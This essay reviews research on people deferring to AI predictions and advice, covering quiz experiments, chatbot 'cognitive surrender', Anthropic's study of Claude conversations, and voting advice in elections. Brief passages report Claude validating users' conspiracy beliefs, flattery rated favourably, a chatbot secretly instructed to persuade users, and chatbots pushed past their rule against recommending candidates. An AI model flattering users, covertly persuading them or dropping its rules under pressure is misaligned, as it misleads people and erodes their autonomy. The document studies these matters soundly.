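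A human expert's prediction had a stronger effect than an AI's. In the third experiment, 303 people read about imagined situations, including one in which a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere. With no prediction involved, people gave up the sure benefit, which in this situation was the other interview, in 10.6% of cases. That rose to 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did. Participants had no money at stake, so the comparison between humans and AI is less secure than the result with real money. It does suggest that AI has acquired a kind of authority that personnel managers, and oracles before them, already had.

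The last experiment repeated the choice over five rounds with 201 people, who saw the prediction and the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B. For the others, it always predicted both boxes, so box B was always empty, and more and more of them learned to take both and get the dollar in the other box. As a result, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Surprisingly, 30.6% of the people whose box B was always empty still took only that box in the final round, twice the share in the earlier experiment with a random generator.

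Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would think the machine was getting to know people. The same thing could happen with the Chinese application assistants. If one predicts that a girl won't choose physics and therefore leaves physics off her list, she probably won't choose it, and the company can count the prediction as correct. A record of correct predictions is good evidence of knowledge only if the people predicted didn't see the predictions and nobody acted on them. Naito and Shirado want the next experiments to use systems that can predict behaviour, which might influence people more than a fake one did.

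### Preferences made in the act of choosing

A deeper objection is that people may not have settled preferences for a machine to discover. Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when they have to choose, instead of drawing on one they already had. In a classic 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one. There may be no fact about which bet such a person really prefers.

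Love may work similarly. Ye and colleagues cite speed-dating research in which the largest share of the variation in desire was specific to the pair, and nothing people reported about themselves beforehand could predict it. This fits the idea that attraction arises when two people meet, though the researchers may also have asked the wrong questions. Wishes about dying change too, and according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody predicted.

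Even if people construct their preferences when asked, a machine might be able to predict them, just as forecasters predict storms that haven't formed yet. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system, still in development, that is meant to learn how a patient's priorities shift between situations instead of treating them as fixed. If it works, it could predict that a patient will put independence first when she imagines a nursing home and a longer life first when she imagines her grandchildren.

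This reply supports the claim that a machine could predict a person's choices, but it weakens the claim that the machine knows what she wants. A perfect model of someone in the 1971 experiment would predict that she picks the safer bet if asked one way and values the riskier one more if asked the other way. To act for her, the machine would have to decide which question counts, and that decision would determine which bet it picks. The better it can predict how the setting affects her choice, the more power it has to choose for her while appearing only to find out what she wants.

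The woman has no hidden answer to consult either, so the objection counts against her knowledge of herself as much as the machine's knowledge of her. But she can make it true that she wants to be a doctor by deciding to become one, and then organise her life around that. The machine can only predict that she will want this, or influence her so that she does.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Park's participants repeated about four in five of their survey answers after two weeks, so many opinions are stable enough for a machine to learn. But people have to decide on a first marriage, career or child before they know what living with the choice is like.

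### A study that could settle it

A proper test would compare the machine's forecasts about people with their own. Suppose 3,000 university applicants each name several courses they would be content to take, and write down what would count, for them, as having chosen well five years later. Before each applicant chooses, she, a close friend and the machine make sealed forecasts of which course she will put first and how she will feel about each one.

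Comparing the forecasts with the applicants' choices would test prediction. Because nobody sees the machine's forecast, it can't come true by influencing anyone.

The machine would also write a sealed account of each applicant's priorities. The applicants would then spend a month discussing their plans with people who hadn't read the accounts. If their considered views usually moved from what they first said towards the machine's accounts, that would be evidence that it knew what they wanted before they did.

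The university would test what is good for people by drawing lots. A third of the applicants would get their own first choice, a third the machine's choice, and a third a random course from their list. The random group is needed because people tend to grow fond of whatever they end up with. Harari's claim would have strong support for this one decision if, after five years, the machine's group were doing clearly better than the first-choice group by the standards each applicant had written down at the start.

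The volunteers would be people who don't mind leaving their degree to a lottery, so they might not be typical. The same experiment would also be very hard to run on marriage, since few couples would agree to a lottery.

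## Whether people hand over decisions when they can

Few people will wait for the results of a five-year lottery before asking a machine what to study. People sometimes hand decisions to an unproven machine and sometimes refuse one with an excellent record, as clinicians did with Meehl's formulas. Psychologists and economists have found plenty of evidence for both tendencies. Their results look contradictory mainly because people have to give up quite different things in different experiments.

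### Paying to stay in charge

The control premium is the expected reward people will give up to decide for themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler measured it with a quiz in *The Control Premium* (2014). Each participant had an anonymous partner and could bet either that she would answer one of her own questions correctly or that her partner would answer a different one correctly. Either bet paid $20 if the answer was right and nothing otherwise.

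Someone who bets on herself may just think she is cleverer than her partner. To account for this, Owens and colleagues measured participants' beliefs before telling them about the bets, according to the 2012 version of the paper. Participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. The payment rule rewarded honesty. The computer drew a random percentage, and if it was higher than the participant's estimate, she got a lottery ticket with that chance of winning $20 instead of being paid for a correct answer. Suppose she thought her chance was 50% but claimed 70%, and the computer drew 60%. She would keep her 50% chance and miss out on the ticket's 60%.

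When she later chose between the bets, she saw only her own two estimates. If she had given herself a 60% chance and her partner 65%, her own question was worth $12 on average and her partner's $13, so betting on herself would cost her an average of a dollar by her own estimates. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because her 60% already includes any overconfidence.

If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of their choices, based on their own estimates. According to the reference entry *control premium*, they did so 65% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings. In the 2012 version, this was $0.62 to $1.19 on a $20 bet, so the average participant would keep betting on herself until she rated her partner's chances about three to six percentage points higher than her own.

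The most common premium for relying on oneself was zero, but more than a quarter of the participants had a positive one, and some would pay to avoid relying on themselves. Telling participants more about their partner's ability made little difference, so those who preferred to rely on themselves weren't simply avoiding an unknown.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used a different method and found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide for more than its practical benefits.

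These results support the sceptics only up to a point. A gap of three to six percentage points is small, and a superintelligent adviser would presumably be ahead by much more. If the premium stayed that size, people would keep decisions for themselves only where the machine was barely better. A $20 quiz bet is also a poor guide to what someone would give up to choose her own husband. The premium might be far larger for that choice, but no experiment of this kind can measure it. The figure may be too low even for the quiz, because participants in another version, who saw the questions instead of their estimates, bet on themselves more often. Owens and his colleagues suspect that people are embarrassed to pay for control when the numbers are in front of them, although overconfidence could also have contributed, since nobody in that version stated any estimates.

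### Aversion and appreciation

The partner in the quiz was another person, but in 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave people a similar choice involving a statistical model. Participants could stake their pay on their own forecasts, for instance of how well business students would do, or on the model's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. People seem to dismiss their own mistakes as bad luck but take a machine's as proof that it doesn't work.

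The aversion is surprisingly easy to overcome. *Don't patronize me!* recounts a later finding by Dietvorst and his colleagues that people who can slightly adjust the result will use an algorithm that predicts far better than they do. This is encouraging for forecast accuracy, but it also suggests that aversion may not keep people in charge, because a company could satisfy its customers with a slider that hardly changes anything.

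Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. They gave participants advice on questions such as how much a person in a photograph weighed. Participants relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

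The two findings are compatible because people can trust their own judgement more than a machine's and still trust the machine more than a stranger. Someone who already relies on a consultant or a doctor will compare the machine with that adviser, and is more likely to prefer it than someone who compares it with their own judgement, which is the case sceptics tend to picture.

People's willingness to rely on algorithms also depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and that they resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies and similarly found that people favoured AI when they thought it more capable than a human and didn't think the task called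 for personal treatment.

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reports a small experiment that fits this pattern. 55 Colombian students chose a guide for each of 30 situations. They chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI 28%. They favored the AI on factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people on social and moral ones. Students who trusted other people less were more likely to choose the AI.

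### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

Most of this research predates chatbots that can explain their answers. People usually discount ordinary advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes research in which decision-makers consistently gave their own judgement too much weight. They accepted that an adviser knew more in general but doubted that this was true in the case at hand.

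Many people accept a chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They tested for it in three experiments, and their pooled analysis covers 1,372 people.

The participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen might cost $2.20 together, with the notebook costing $2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

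In the third experiment, some participants also earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | First experiment | Third experiment, no reward | Third experiment, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
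| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback helped everyone, but they didn't remove the damage from wrong advice. In the last column, people with a misleading chatbot still did almost 19 points worse than people with none. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot were more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

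The paper gives at least three figures for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong advice: 79.8% in the first experiment, 73.2% across all the experiments, and 57.9% with reward and feedback. All three count only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, so they followed bad advice on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong.

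Even the lower figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice reduced it by 14.3 points in the first experiment. If the advice affected only the people who opened the chat, they got about 27 fewer puzzles right per hundred, which is a large effect but far below 80.

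"Surrender" also makes the behaviour sound more foolish than it was. In the first experiment, participants who had a chatbot that was right half the time got about 51% of the puzzles right, more than those who worked alone. If they had relied on it just as much, a chatbot that was right only 37% of the time would still have improved their scores slightly. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that surrender can be adaptive, and that what matters is knowing when the AI is helping you think and when it is thinking for you.

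The participants were not very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment they followed 92.7% of the right answers they looked up and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Reward and feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Participants got both together, so we can't tell which one caused the increase. If it was mainly the feedback, the remedy won't work well for choices like a career or a marriage, where the results take years to appear.

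### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people would admit to not knowing an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Most people can't answer such questions, whereas anyone could in principle work out the puzzles Shaw and Nave used. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

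In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. In the combined data from the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must therefore have got questions wrong with the AI that they would have got right without it.

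Money helped a little here too. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where they were reminded of this before every question, they asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. They would still have done much better by admitting they didn't know. Judging by the average scores, a typical participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while one without it lost about 3.

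In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, which is closer to how many people now encounter AI, such as in summaries at the top of search results. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain their results because the tool was bad, but the participants didn't know that. The researchers picked the questions because language models tend to fail on them, and several stronger models often answered all but the hardest correctly. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has a decent reason to believe its answer about a turtle. The participants' confidence is harder to justify, since people without AI scored their confidence at 30 out of 100 on the same questions, and one short, unsourced answer more than doubled it. The researchers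 haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

### What people ask Claude to decide

Decisions about careers and marriages are very different from puzzles and film trivia. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at real use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was in effect studying its own product. Another Claude model read the conversations and rated each relevant one from "none" to "severe".

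The researchers checked whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs about reality, whether the user was leaving moral judgements to the AI, and whether the user was leaving it decisions or actions that depend on personal values. Each of the three occurred in severe form in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Distortion of beliefs was the most common, at 0.076%, but many of those cases have little to do with handing over decisions. In some, Claude told users they were right that others were conspiring against them.

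In the cases closest to a handover, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sometimes for more than a hundred messages. Claude supplied the exact wording, emojis and timing, and the users seemed to send what it wrote with few or no changes.

Sharma and colleagues measured what they call disempowerment *potential*, which they compare to a patient's dependence on her doctor. The patient relies on the doctor for both her treatment and her understanding of her illness. This could harm her, but whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her interest. Similarly, a shy man who sends Claude's messages word for word has handed over much of the decision about what to say. He may be better off if the messages express what he feels, but the conversation may not show whether they do.

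The researchers therefore also searched for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user writing that a message "wasn't me". They found such signs for actions in 0.018% of conversations and for false beliefs in 0.048%, but none for moral judgements. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice have no particular reason to come back and say so.

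Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8% of conversations. The rate was about 5% for both health and wellness and society and culture, and less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate is low partly because people write so much code with Claude. It is also a share of conversations, so it doesn't measure how many people are affected or what share of their important decisions they bring to a chatbot.

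Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. In this set, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. New models came out around then, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. One explanation is that flattery pleases people in the moment. The researchers also allow for "a robust human desire to defer", which would fit Harari's forecast. Ratings given soon after the advice can't distinguish between these explanations.

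### What people say they would hand over

People are choosier when asked in advance. Wheeler and her colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

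| Area | Average (0 to 4) | "None" | "The entire amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | – | 25.3% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | – | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | – | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Trust in the AI was strongly linked to how much of the task people wanted it to do. Other things being equal, people who trusted it one point more on a five-point scale gave answers about half a point further towards handing over the task. Worries about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

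Participants also described how they would like the AI to work. One wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues present this wish to keep final authority as common, but by their own count only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, choose or overrule. Many of the other participants may have taken that right for granted, and about two thirds asked for an AI that would help them or work alongside them. Still, the figure is too low to show that most people have thought about who should make the final decision.

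In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people more directly how much authority they would give an AI. Participants saw three AI advisers discuss everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They then imagined new tasks and chose which adviser, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for them to check, or allow to act on their behalf. Participants were more reluctant to give an adviser more authority, rejecting all three in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act. They were still willing to let an adviser act for them in the other 62%, though they knew that nothing would actually happen.

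### Why people say one thing and do another

The surveys mostly measure how much authority people are willing to give an AI, while the chatbot experiments measure whether people defer to it. A person could tell Wheeler that she would never let an AI decide about her health, and that same evening accept a chatbot's wrong answer about her medication. She wouldn't have broken her word, because she still had the final say even though she didn't use it.

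| Evidence | Degree of handover | What people did or said |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Standing authority, over one quiz question | Gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings, on average, to rely on themselves |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Standing authority over a set of forecasts, or a default if people could adjust them | Avoided a model they had seen make mistakes, but accepted one they could adjust slightly |
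| Shaw and Nave | Advice | Followed 58% to 80% of the wrong answers they looked up |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Advice, sometimes unrequested | Almost stopped saying "I don't know" |
| Sharma and colleagues | Advice, or a default where Claude wrote messages ready to send | Left value-laden decisions to Claude in a small share of conversations |
| Park and colleagues | Advice, default, and acting for the user | Refused more often as the AI's authority grew |
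| Wheeler and colleagues | Unclear, since the main question was about work and not approval | Wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers |

People are most reluctant near the top of the scale and most deferential at the bottom, probably in part because experiments on standing authority make them think about who should decide. Owens's participants had to pick themselves or their partner, and Park's had to say whether an AI could act for them. Someone who types a problem into a chatbot gets an answer without ever having to decide whether to hand anything over. The people in Naito and Shirado's experiments who gave up a guaranteed dollar because of an AI's supposed prediction hadn't agreed to obey it either.

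Effort also matters, because telling a researcher that you would check an AI's work is easier than checking it, which takes time each time and will usually find nothing wrong. People may also stop checking without noticing. Shaw told Dolan that users often surrender without realising it, and the rise in confidence in both sets of experiments makes that plausible, because a person who feels sure of an answer has little reason to go back over it.

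The stakes could also account for some of the gap. Participants risked a few cents on a puzzle or a film question, and they might be much more careful about surgery. Small rewards did make people more careful in these experiments, which supports this explanation. The conversations with Claude are some evidence against it, because signs of heavy reliance were most common in personal matters, where people presumably care most about the result.

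If this reading is right, a company that asks its customers for standing authority over their careers will meet considerable resistance, while one that just answers their questions will meet very little. Harari's account of growing trust describes the second company quite well, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to test his next step, from relying on advice to giving a system the power to act. Wheeler and her colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, by about 0.16 points on the 0-to-4 scale. Using AI may make people comfortable with handing over more, but it is just as possible that the people who were happiest to delegate were the first to try it.

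## What happens to elections and markets when machines choose

Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle loses a few cents, but if a tenth of the electorate accepts the same wrong answer about a candidate, the result affects everyone else too. Harari's claim that elections and free markets "might cease to make sense" is about the meaning of people's choices, but both also have practical uses. Elections pool the judgement of millions of people and let them dismiss a government, and markets help bakers decide how much bread to bake. Elections and markets could still do some of this after people hand their choices to algorithms.

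### A thousand voters and one adviser

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. Suppose 1,001 voters choose between two candidates for mayor, one of whom would run the town better, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking that candidate. On average about 551 voters get it right, and the better candidate needs only 501. The standard deviation in the number of correct votes is about 16 (√(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45)), so a shortfall of 50 is very rare, and the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

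Suppose 200 of these voters stop judging for themselves and follow the same chatbot. If it picks the wrong candidate, the other 801 cast only about 441 votes for the right one, 60 short of a majority, and she wins about once in 100,000 elections. If it picks the right candidate, she wins easily. The town is therefore right almost exactly as often as the chatbot is. Even with only about 90 followers, a wrong pick by the chatbot cuts the right candidate's chance of winning to about half.

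| Voters following one chatbot | Majority right when the chatbot is wrong | Majority right overall, if the chatbot is right 55% of the time | Majority right overall, if the chatbot is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 90 | 51% | 78% | 95% |
| 200 | Almost never | 55% | 90% |

The town gets worse at choosing mayors (last column), even though each follower raises the accuracy of her own vote from 55% to 90%. To do any good, a chatbot that many people follow has to be more accurate than the majority, not just the average voter. One that was right 99.99% of the time would meet that standard, but the improvement would be tiny and the town would depend on it completely.

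A wrong adviser becomes a danger to an election when about one voter in eleven follows it, and that share stays the same as the electorate grows. In a country with a million voters, a wrong adviser followed by 10% of them would be practically certain to decide the result.

Real elections break Condorcet's assumptions. His model requires two options, one of which is better for everybody, and voters who are each more likely than not to choose it and who make their mistakes independently. But people disagree about what a good mayor would do, and they read the same newspapers and inherit their parents' loyalties, so no actual electorate is right 99.9% of the time. A popular television presenter in 1970 could have led many voters into the same mistake, just as the chatbot could.

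In the model, a chatbot can also improve the result. If a widespread misunderstanding leaves each voter only 45% likely to be right, the majority is right in about one election in a thousand. If two hundred voters followed a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the majority would be right in about 90% of elections. Whether a good adviser helps therefore depends heavily on how likely voters are to be right without it, which is what Brennan and his critics disagree about.

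### Several advisers that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is more advisers. If the 200 followers split evenly among five unrelated chatbots, each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 86% of the time, compared with 55% when they all use one. With twenty chatbots, the figure is about 97%.

Unrelated chatbots may be hard to find. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market of ten agents running on the same model, which together were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent advisers:

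effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

For five advisers whose errors correlate at 0.78, that comes to about 1.2.

The first of these correlations probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to everything will make the same error on every question, so their errors will correlate perfectly even though neither copied the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that two models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard, and that whether they agree "too much" depends on the baseline. This matters for working out why models fail together, but the town gets the wrong mayor whatever the reason.

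A single chatbot might also give different people different advice. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky and colleagues, who thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If the answers vary at random, a popular chatbot is less dangerous in Condorcet's model, because its followers no longer all make the same mistake. If the answers vary to match what each user already believes, the chatbot makes users more confident without giving them new information.

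Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call the general risk a "monoculture of advice". They expect it to depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar the answers are, and how closely people follow the advice. They caution that existing studies mostly measure what people say they do, and don't yet show that many people leave important decisions to AI.

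### How voters used chatbots in 2026

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ten per cent had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for in the November 2026 midterm elections, and 21% to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

Ten per cent is uncomfortably close to one in eleven, but it is a share of adults, many of whom don't vote. These adults also use several chatbots, and they won't all do what the chatbots suggest. Anthropic found requests for whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one September week. That is a share of conversations, not of people, and somebody may ask about an election once and about recipes every evening.

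NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Johnson explained that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's movement, then asked about immigration, where his views are further to the left. He used ChatGPT as an adviser and had some idea of its faults, calling it "kind of a people pleaser". Another voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he didn't have the time or desire to do the research he used to do, and posted a video encouraging others to follow his example.

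Chatbots were often unreliable even on plain facts. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a test of seven of them for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version.

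The differences between chatbots matter more than their average performance, because a voter who uses the worst one gets much worse information than her neighbour, and probably neither of them knows it. Results also differed by language. In the states where the researchers tested both Spanish and English, 32% of the Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

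Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that NPR's journalists also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three more prompts, including one saying that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both an imaginary liberal and an imaginary conservative, though not to an independent. A company's rule against recommending candidates is not much of a barrier, although the test was small and the journalists were trying to get round the rule.

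### A party that fits, by whose measure?

Many European voters already use voting advice applications, websites that compare a user's answers on policy with the positions of the parties. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) used data from a German election study to test a chatbot in the same role. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, told it how important each issue was to them, and asked it to recommend a party.

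For a slim majority of these voters, Gemini chose a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. In just over 10% of cases, its recommendation risked a worse match. People with little interest in politics or little formal education, who seldom use the existing websites, gained most. This supports the optimists in the debate about better judges, since a tool that most helps the least informed voters would make their votes better reflect their own views.

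Gemini also recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza couldn't trace the cause of these differences. So even advice tailored to each person's views can push a whole electorate in one direction.

Their formula is open to argument too. It multiplies the distance between voter and party on each issue by the issue's importance, adds up the results, and picks the party with the lowest total. An invented voter puts herself at 3 on climate, where 1 means putting the climate before growth, and at 8 on immigration, where 11 means the tightest limits. Party A stands at 4 and 3, and party B at 7 and 7. If the formula ignores importance, A is 6 points away (1 + 5) and B is 5 (4 + 1), so it recommends B. If she rates climate at 5 for importance and immigration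 at 3, A scores 20 (5 × 1 + 3 × 5) and B scores 23 (5 × 4 + 3 × 1), so it recommends A.

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss website Smartvote showing that seemingly small choices in the site's formula can substantially change what it recommends, even when the voter and the parties stay the same. Outsiders can at least inspect such a website's formula and argue with it, which they can't do with Gemini's.

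### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Somebody who controls a popular chatbot could deliberately bias its advice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test how well this would work. After 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It was to do so only when the subject came up naturally, and always against the person's existing view.

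After eight weeks, the estimated effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month was one percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily have been chance. A broader measure of opinion showed a small shift that was probably real. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view. That conversation moved support by 21 points.

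The chatbot's quiet persuasion failed largely because people rarely talked about anything related to a basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the idea to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but the chatbot still raised the idea with only 60% of them.

This is reassuring about people who use a chatbot to plan holidays, but much less so about people who ask it how to vote, because they start the political conversation themselves. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, and every conversation pushed the same way as strongly as the open argument did, the result would move by about two points, enough to decide a close election. That estimate is probably too high for a contest between well-known candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, when most people had thought far more about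 Trump than about a basic income, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only about four points towards her on a 100-point scale.

Campaigns can try to influence voters through chatbots they don't own. NPR reported that they have begun writing material for chatbots to find and repeat, which may be cheaper than persuading voters one at a time.

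### Albania's minister without a decision

Some people would also let machines replace politicians. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people in eleven countries about giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. Of the Europeans, 51% were in favour, including 66% of Spaniards, while 69% of the British were against. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the answers may reflect contempt for politicians more than trust in algorithms. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

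Albania seemed to go furthest in handing decisions to a machine. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state, and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens get documents from a government website. But the decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

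More than a year later, Diella still doesn't decide who wins a contract. In a 2026 speech published in the government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Albania was ready to begin building the new electronic procurement system. Diella is to gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, people will still make the decisions. Even the planned system is therefore somewhere between advice and a default on the scale from advice to standing authority.

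Rama's own figures also weaken the case for a machine. He said that contracts awarded by direct negotiation, without a public announcement, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the year before he spoke. If that is right, nearly all the improvement came from ordinary legal and administrative reform.

The state agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and co-operation with a criminal group, according to 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, which cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation doesn't establish guilt, but software's immunity to bribery is worth little if someone can bribe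 the officials who write its instructions.

### What a price knows

Harari's slogan "the customer is always right" expresses what economists call consumer sovereignty, the idea that buyers ultimately decide what an economy produces because firms that make things people won't buy go out of business. Advertising and monopolies have always limited this. Still, a town can get a better bakery without anyone having to persuade a ministry that it needs one, if enough people stop buying from the old one.

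The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to leave choices with individuals. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular time and place. For example, a shipper knows which boat will leave half empty this week, but that fact is useless by the time an official has collected it.

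Hayek thought that prices solve this problem, and his example was tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal, the price rises. Millions of people then adjust, including a can manufacturer on the other side of the world who uses less tin or switches to something else, although hardly any of them know why the price rose.

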